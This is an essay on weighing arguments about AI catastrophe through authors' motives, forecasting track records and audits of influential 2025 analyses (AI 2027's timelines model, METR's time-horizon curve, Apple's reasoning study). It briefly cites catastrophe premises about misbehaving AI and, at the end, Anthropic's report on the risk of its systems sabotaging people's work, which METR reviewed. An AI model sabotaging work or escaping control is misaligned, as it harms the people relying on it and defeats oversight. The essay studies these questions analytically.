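Lobbying is usually easier to interpret. Investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. This supports the charge that commercial interest favours light regulation, but a company that sincerely believed its systems were safe would also oppose rules it considered pointless. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety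 rules. We can't tell from the request alone whose interest it served, because such rules could restrain OpenAI or replace stricter laws in individual states.

A planned share sale, which *The Business Times* described OpenAI as heading for in August 2026, changes the incentives again. A company about to sell shares wants buyers to think its technology is powerful and its future secure, so it has reason to play down any danger that might bring a ban. But companies that sell shares to the public also have to list the risks, and investors can sue over a serious omission, so a warning in the sale documents may come from cautious lawyers. It would be more revealing if the company told investors and legislators different things about the same danger. Checking for this is a version of Johnson's comparison test that anyone can apply.

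### How far a motive should move the flaw probability

The drug studies give a rough size for the adjustment. The Cochrane ratio implied that about 21% of favourable sponsored results might owe their direction to the sponsor. Oostrom's figures give about 29%, if the average rate of significant results is close to the rate without sponsorship. Take 20% as a round number for an author who has a strong stake and controls what appears in print, and suppose that each such result counts as a flaw. If a disinterested author's argument would have a flaw probability f, the interested author's argument for the convenient conclusion has

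0.2 + 0.8f

A starting chance of 5% that an argument is flawed becomes 24%, and 30% becomes 44%. For two of the earlier reports, this changes the reader's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. If a developer puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, her estimate is about 1 in 210 instead of 1 in 1,000, with the same fallback probability of 2%. If a safety organisation puts it at 99%, her estimate is about 60% instead of 72%, with the same fallback probability of 10%.

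Applying this adjustment to arguments about AI is a guess. It may be too small, because these arguments leave more room for judgement than a trial with a fixed measure of success. It may be too large if the author has published the full reasoning, registered the tests beforehand or let hostile reviewers examine the work. If the author's conclusion goes against their own interests, the probability of a flaw should be lower than f.

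Learning that an author has a motive will usually change a reader's estimate less than these figures suggest, because most people who write about AI for a living have a motive. Suppose three-quarters of authors in a field have a strong stake, and the chance of a flaw is 44% for them and 30% for the rest. A reader who knows nothing about the author should already put the chance at about 40%, so learning of the motive raises it by only about four points.

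A motive is more useful as a guide to which way an error would go. If the developer's report is flawed, the flaw probably made the risk look too small, so the reader should look for dangers the authors left out and set her fallback probability well above their figure. If the safety organisation's report is flawed, the risk is probably lower than stated. These motives don't show that either report contains an error, since authors with sound arguments also have salaries and reputations to protect. The Brookhaven committee's stake in the collider suggested which way a mistake would lean, but Kent found the mistake by checking the committee's numbers.

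## What the forecasting records of people who argue about AI show

A reader who cannot check an argument about AI can often check whether its author's earlier forecasts came true. Many of the people who argue about catastrophe have also predicted how fast AI would improve, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Their record is useful only if forecasting skill lasts and carries over from the subjects they have forecast to the one they are now arguing about.

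### Do good forecasters stay good?

The best evidence comes from a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 of the project's forecasts, by 743 people about 199 events over two years. The project judged people by their Brier score, the squared gap between their probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year, and the best forecaster scored 0.14.

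About 70% of the top performers, called superforecasters, kept that status the following year. Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex gives the year-to-year correlation in accuracy as 0.65. Luck would not produce figures like these, but some of the persistence may have come from working with other strong forecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* explains that the project moved its best people into elite teams each year.

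Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that accuracy persisted less in a later competition. They split 188 questions into an earlier and a later half and compared 326 volunteers' accuracy on each. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they measured accuracy. Volunteers who were one standard deviation better than average in the first half would therefore, on average, be only about 0.4 standard deviations better in the second.

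They also found that once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence and thinking style did. Until about 40 had resolved, the most useful part of the record was how many forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they revised their answers. After that, past accuracy was the best guide. Few people who argue about AI catastrophe have published 40 forecasts precise enough to score.

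### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Most questions in these competitions resolved within weeks or months. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored much longer-range forecasts, which Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes in national borders over the same periods.

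Specialists in nuclear weapons did better than the other participants on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast, according to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up paper. Given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that did not, specialists would have rated the first as more likely to do so about 97% of the time, and generalists about 89%. On the border questions, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

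Expertise therefore helped for 25 years in one subject and made no difference in the other, and a reader in 1997 would have had little way to tell which subject it would help in.

These results come from very few people and events. Only 15 participants counted as nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Participants also answered in steps of 10% and were told to round very small chances down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk, which is the kind of difference that matters most for reassuring reports about AI.

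### Yudkowsky's early predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and many people found this frightening because they respected him. Garfinkel argued in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) that they should not give his estimate more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject at length. Most of the post is about Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

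The oldest forecast dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. He expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet to arrive "no later than 2010", and thought human extinction would follow by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute originally planned to build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology arrived.

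In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass human abilities "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also worked on a new programming language, Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. This work seems to have been of little use to later AI research.

The third example is from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who would find some deep insights and write an AI that could reprogram itself. It would need little computing power and would soon transform the world. Hanson suggested this meant the economy would grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky replied that such a rate was plausible only at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that several years of slower progress would come first. Hanson thought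 Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and both have been central to progress since. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel found some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate more reasonable than Hanson's.

Garfinkel also criticised two cases where he thought Yudkowsky had treated an argument for AI risk as much stronger than it was. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failed predictions into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but mainly because his plans to build an AI had ignored the difficulty of making it safe.

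### What a list of misses can show

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a full survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already very highly regarded and often drew attention to his own successes.

A list of misses doesn't show how many predictions were made. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% flaw probability for authors of this kind and gives that figure the weight of 20 claims. She then counts Yudkowsky's two clearest misses, on nanotechnology and on the date of advanced AI. If those were his only two predictions that could be checked, the track-record formula raises the flaw probability to 36%. If he made 20 such predictions and the other 18 came true, it falls to 20%. For the report that puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with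 a fallback of 10%, her estimate would fall from 72% to 67% in the first case and rise to 81% in the second.

Garfinkel conceded that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky believed at 20, but he gave reasons for doing so. He argued that the belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one, since both are predictions of near-certain doom from a new technology. Yudkowsky had also thought about it at length, and few people of that age devote years of work to a danger they expect to kill everyone. These reasons justify giving the prediction some weight, but a failed prediction from 1999 is still weaker evidence about an argument from 2022 than a recent one would be.

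The basement scenario is harder to count against Yudkowsky, because a sudden leap was also a central premise of the early arguments for AI catastrophe. A reader who has already lowered her confidence in those arguments because progress took a different path should not lower it again because Yudkowsky made the same mistake.

Garfinkel later conceded that the post's main claim needed more support than he had given it, because he had not weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his years of thought and original ideas. He also conceded that he should have explained how he found the examples. He had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old documents, and then used the cases that came to mind first. He said he might drop one of the two examples about overrated arguments. He still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

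### Should pioneers get more credit?

The main reply in the comments was apparently by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, as the commenter calls himself Richard in a worked example. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but rejected the conclusion. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that other researchers have cleaner records mostly because they have made few big claims. He thought deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been right about that before almost anyone else.

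He proposed correcting for the overconfidence and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and the other researchers are 10% sure. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives it 30% of the weight gets

(0.3 × 0.45) + (0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.2

or about twice the figure they would get from the other researchers alone. He considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding what to fund.

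Another commenter replied that the exact probability of AI killing everyone can matter far more than that. If it is 99.99%, work to prevent a deadly pandemic will matter in only one future in 10,000. If it is below 50%, the same work loses less than half its value.

Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an innovative thinker is a separate question from whether to trust their probabilities. He seems to be right when it comes to estimating the chance that an argument is flawed. A pioneer's record is a good reason to read their arguments, but much weaker evidence that the arguments are sound. Garfinkel added that the first person to take an idea seriously may simply need less evidence than other people, and may also be attached to the idea. But a pioneer has usually had longer to find the objections.

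The reply does identify a real unfairness in judging people by their misses. Suppose one author makes 40 checkable predictions and gets 12 wrong, while another makes two and gets both right. A critic could write a damaging article about the first author but would have nothing to say about the second, even though two correct predictions are hardly any evidence of skill. Judging by misses also favours people who publish cautious averages of everyone's opinion over people who publish their own views.

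### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith's catastrophe a 65% chance, has one of the best reputations for forecasting AI. His reputation comes largely from a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted the next five years of AI. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, before listing some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a growth in AI propaganda that did not happen.

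Alexander had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he had a stake in how Kokotajlo's record was judged. The post may also owe some of its fame to luck. If 200 people each publish a scenario that has a 5% chance of looking prophetic five years later, about ten will look prophetic, and readers will hear mostly about those ten. This selection is the opposite of Garfinkel's, and it makes a record look better than it should.

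The next scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and described AI progress month by month up to the arrival of superintelligence. Two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, presented their forecasting records as credentials. Their biographies said that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well and that Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a research institute.

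They graded their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table shows four of them.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
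| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they have since put it closer to 75%. At 65%, the period between AI automating all coding and reaching superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

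The 65% depended on several choices. Across the 15 individual predictions, progress averaged 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%, but seven of the predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged over categories instead. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point, as one of them explained in a comment at Second Thoughts. Part of the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified may also be due to the faulty problems that OpenAI's audit found in it.

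Authors who grade themselves have an incentive to be generous. These authors reported 65% when they could have defended 84%, which is some evidence of honesty because the lower figure made their scenario look worse.

They also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They acknowledged that some of these were easy. For example, the prediction that companies would write documents to guide their models' behaviour was already true when they published it. Others were vague enough to dispute. They had predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots threatened or abused users, but they were unsure whether to count the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", because users had partly provoked it.

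### Sceptics, enthusiasts and claims without dates

Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that can be scored. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, is a partial exception. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes his prediction that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. This forecast has a clear test and a deadline. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is best known for the claim that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. That claim has no deadline, so neither continued improvement in the models nor a stall of a few years would settle it.

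Even when sceptics set a deadline, a correct prediction that something won't happen this year is weak evidence of insight, because most dramatic things don't happen in any given year. Someone who answered "no" to every such question would have done well without understanding AI. The same collection contains several failed predictions by enthusiasts. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the evaluator graded as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that a system he was involved with would reach his definition of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not.

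Companies make forecasts too, and Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher credited the company for making a prediction but thought it was too imprecise to test. He wrote a more exact version and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, that will count against Anthropic's forecasts of timing, but it will be little evidence against the company's claims that its current systems are safe.

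Another sceptic recorded his forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* because he realised he could not gloat later unless he published them first. He predicted that "Nothing particularly scary happens" and that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". People who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about whether these forecasts came true.

Long-range forecasts are often vague. When Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in old ones, it found many that were too imprecise to judge and others that depended on information nobody could find any more. Authors also have a reason to be vague. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work out a specific story, even an unlikely one. If a scenario contains 15 independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all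 of them come true is 3.5%. Its author will almost certainly have misses to explain, unlike someone who wrote only that AI "will bring major changes".

### The Persuasion Tournament

The fairest comparison between the camps comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which everyone answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The two sides argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

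By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
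| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would fit them about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But all four probably happened mainly because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5, based on average probabilities of 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. A reasonable ratio lies between these figures, probably much closer to the lower one.

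The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the Institute's questions. Both expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts' error was larger. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI and climate questions were mostly answered by different experts, each forecasting in their own field. But both results would follow if experts tend to expect rapid change in the technology they study, since their forecasts would then be good only when the technology advanced quickly.

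Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and probably beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Extending the current trend may therefore be a better way to predict how good AI will be next year than relying on a famous forecaster.

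The Institute also ranked participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the rankings with their estimates of the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results give no evidence that people who worry about AI forecast better or worse than people who dismiss the danger.

The test could have missed a weak link between skill and opinion, because accuracy over a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes correlations look weaker. If the scores here were as reliable as those that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.13. With 169 people, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction. A strong link would probably still have shown up. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher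 Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### From the pace of AI to the chance of catastrophe

Someone who has correctly predicted the pace of AI has shown some understanding of one part of the argument about catastrophe, but that part can be small. The first of Carlsmith's six premises, that people will be able to build highly capable AI systems by 2070, is the one that fast progress supports most directly. In 2023, superforecasters gave it an 80% chance. Even if the true figure was 100%, the product of their six answers would rise only from about 0.21% to 0.26%.

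Their estimate was low mainly because they doubted the last three premises, about how much harm misbehaving systems would do. The benchmark results provide almost no evidence about those premises. Faster progress could raise some of the later probabilities by leaving less time to prepare, but a forecaster's score on MMLU does not show whether they judged that effect correctly. Similarly, Kokotajlo's record is good evidence for his views on when AI will automate coding but much weaker evidence for his 65% estimate.

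Forecasters with good records can still disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland are both accomplished forecasters and had worked on the same model, but when they graded *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### How many forecasts it would take

The track-record formula gives the length of record needed to change the flaw probability substantially. If all of an author's claims have been correct, the probability halves once the number of claims equals the weight given to the base rate, whatever the base rate is. The number of failures needed to double the probability depends on both the weight and the base rate.

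| Weight of the base rate | Correct claims in a row to halve any flaw probability | Failures in a row to double 5% | Failures in a row to double 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 claims | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 100 claims | 100 | 6 | 75 |

Failures are much more informative when the starting probability of a flaw is low, because they are more surprising. In a field where arguments are often flawed, a few more bad ones are only weak evidence about their author's reliability.

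These numbers assume that each claim is clearly right or wrong. A forecast with a probability attached is different, since someone who gives an event a 60% chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten. They also assume that the claims are independent, which forecasts about AI usually are not. If every pair of n forecasts has a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

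independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 15 quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* would count as about four, and no number of them could ever count as more than five. For a reader who starts at 30% with a weight of 20 claims, even an endless run of correct forecasts of this kind would lower the flaw probability only to 24%. To do better, an author would need correct forecasts about a variety of things, such as what governments would do, how companies would respond to accidents and which safety methods would work.

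All this assumes that a forecast about AI progress is as informative as a checked argument about catastrophe. If it took ten such forecasts to equal one checked argument, which is only a guess, halving the flaw probability with a weight of 20 would take 200 independent successful forecasts. Nobody in the debate has a record nearly that long. By comparison, a single audit that catches half of all flaws and raises no false alarms would lower the flaw probability from 30% to about 18% if it found nothing wrong.

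## Arguments about AI that were audited after publication

Few arguments about AI get a thorough audit, because someone has to read the equations, run the code and compare both with the text, usually without pay. Four influential arguments from 2025 did get close scrutiny. Two were about how fast AI is improving, one about how well it reasons, and one about whether a developer's own systems were safe.

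### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* supported its scenario with a model of when a leading company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend in AI systems' time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given rate of success. With Eli Lifland's estimates as inputs, this version gave a median date of August 2027.

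When the model came out in April 2025, a reader had good reasons to trust it. Kokotajlo and Lifland had strong forecasting records. They had published their code, offered to pay people who found mistakes, and said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text. But they also wanted to warn the public about AI, and an early date makes a warning more urgent.

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the models' equations and code. Titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who did the work in their spare time and claimed no expertise in AI.

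One target was the curve that the authors had used in 40% to 45% of their simulations. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, all the doublings together take

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and α at 10%, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. The formula does not include the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

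AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the curve on the grounds that an AI better than people at every task could do whatever a person can do in any length of time, so its horizon would be infinite. METR's researchers had made the same point. The response also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are.

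This answers the nanosecond test well but leaves a bigger problem. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends on only two numbers, and the original version fixed one of them, the 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty. At 5%, the 45 months would become 90. Lifland gave the percentage a range in a later version.

METR's data could not show which forecast was right either. When titotal fitted two different curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers, both fitted closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

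The critique also led to the discovery of a plain bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once superhuman coders exist. When titotal ran the calculation backwards to 2022, the factor came out at about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The formula in the code turned out not to be the one Lifland had intended. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set the factor at

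√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the gain above 1, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The simulated research therefore sped up much too early. Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months.

A widely shared graph, which Scott Alexander had called *AI 2027*'s prediction, did not come from the model. Each doubling got 15% easier according to its caption, but 10% easier in the model. An early version also showed one AI system's horizon as 30 minutes, when METR's figure was 15. The authors later found another bug in the code that drew the graph. They apologised, but pointed out that the graph showed faster progress in 2025 than the model's central forecast did. They had therefore understated the support for their forecast when they compared new test results with the graph.

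The auditor, titotal, also made a mistake, accusing the write-up's authors in the original post of leaving out a number. titotal later found the number in a table and apologised.

Lifland replied within five hours and offered titotal $500. He first wrote that the criticisms were not strong enough to move the authors' overall median significantly, and later edited this to say that they plausibly would. The authors eventually made every fix that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had persuaded them to make, along with a few small improvements of their own. The model's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Counted from April 2025, the median wait almost doubled, from 28 months to 55.

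The model no longer supported its stated median, so it was flawed in the sense used here. The weaker claim that 2027 was a serious possibility still held. Lifland's personal forecast held up better than his model. When the model came out, his own median was 2030, mainly because he expected factors missing from the model to cause more delays than accelerations.

AI Futures Project calls corrections of this size normal and cites one in the opposite direction. Fixing an error in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson would move its median forward from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a fair defence of the authors' competence, but it is also a reason to start with a high probability that any model of this kind is flawed, whatever date it predicts.

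Publishing the code did not guarantee that readers would find the problems. One reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, had run the code before the critique appeared. That reader distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems.

### A curve that was too flat

The *AI 2027* model started from METR's measurements, so the two arguments are not independent. METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

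P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the system's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake in how METR had fitted this curve. The code included a penalty for large values of β. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. As a result, METR had overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and tended to understate those of the weakest. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, about a year after introducing the measure, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

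A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, AI systems reached each level less than six weeks later than METR had thought. The error did not affect the main claim, that horizons are growing exponentially.

Some of METR's other choices matter more. The table shows how METR's changes to the analysis affect the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring system at the time.

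| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 12 hours |
| Pretend it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because a system that did strictly better would get a lower score. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the point where it crosses 50%.

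The adjustment for errors in the human times is very uncertain. METR added artificial errors to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to error-free data. The added errors sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is only about 1.2 doublings below the highest, or less than five months of progress at the faster rate.

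In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (January 2026), one of the original paper's main authors had warned readers not to rely on the exact figures, writing that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. METR noted that different conventions for timing the human workers could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, and a 20% cut is a change by a factor of exactly 1.25.

### Other criticism of METR's method

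Witkin's *Against the METR graph* went much further and argued that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. It mainly criticized METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. METR had recruited engineers largely through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, and despite bonuses for speed, most of them could earn more by working slowly. On a set of problems from METR's own software, METR's staff were 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers it had hired. The horizons may therefore greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI can do in place of an expert who knows the project.

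A common reply is that the growth rate does not change if all the human times are too long by the same factor. Witkin answers that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks but five times too long for ten-hour tasks, progress from the first to the second would be 6.9 doublings instead of 9.2, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 9.4 months. That correction would be important, but AI would still be improving exponentially. Witkin's evidence supports a slower trend better than it supports his claim that the graph is beyond saving.

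METR's later analysis supports him on one point. METR's published intervals don't account for the large errors in the human times. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length.

The same analysis partly answers another of Witkin's criticisms. He estimated that about a third of the main set of tasks had public solutions, which AI systems might have memorised. When METR left out all its public tasks, most horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the system on any of those tasks.

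Other critics focused on the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading systems improved during 2025. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors accepted the general point and explained that the team had made about as few tasks as would give acceptable error bars. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For 26 of those 31, however, METR had only estimates of how long a person would need.

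These critics relied heavily on information METR had published, including its list of tasks and the comparison with its own staff. Some also got help from people connected to METR. A statistician who works with METR replied to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, and agreed with how it calculated the 80% horizons.

Checking the statistics cannot settle whether the tasks resemble real work. According to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an interview that statistical noise is a tiny fraction of the real uncertainty, and that almost all of the uncertainty is about how well the results carry over outside the tests.

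### Puzzles that nobody could solve

Arguments that AI is weaker than it looks can contain flaws too. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of AI systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the systems four kinds of puzzle and made each gradually harder. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy fell to zero. The systems also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had room for more. Many readers took this as evidence that such systems do not really reason.

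Apple lagged behind its rivals in AI, so it stood to gain from a result that made their systems look weak. Some critics also pointed out that the lead author was an intern, although the other authors included experienced researchers. Neither fact would have helped a reader find the problems in the paper.

Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy described two of these within about a week, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted the systems' answers as failures.

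The other problem was the length of the answers. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which AI systems write, a solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, but the systems had a limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, systems could write one.

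Gary Marcus replied that the token limit could not explain the whole pattern, because systems were already failing with eight disks. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens at ten tokens a move. At that rate, the limit could explain failures with 13 or more disks, but not with fewer.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated Apple's Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The systems still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. On river crossings that had a solution, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The objection about unsolvable puzzles therefore overturned Apple's river-crossing result, but output limits explained only part of the Tower of Hanoi result.

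Lawsen's paper had mistakes of its own, including in its mathematics, and he later said he had written it as a joke with the help of an AI system. A reader who dismissed it for that reason would have missed a correct objection that anyone could verify.

### A developer's report on its own systems

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its AI systems would sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic, which had an obvious stake in the answer, concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

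METR reviewed Anthropic's report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but disagreed with parts of the argument and the evidence. Anthropic published the review alongside the report, so readers had an outside assessment from the start.

METR's agreement counts as a second argument only if METR had reasons other than Anthropic's evidence to think the risk was low. METR is independent of Anthropic, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased systems, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

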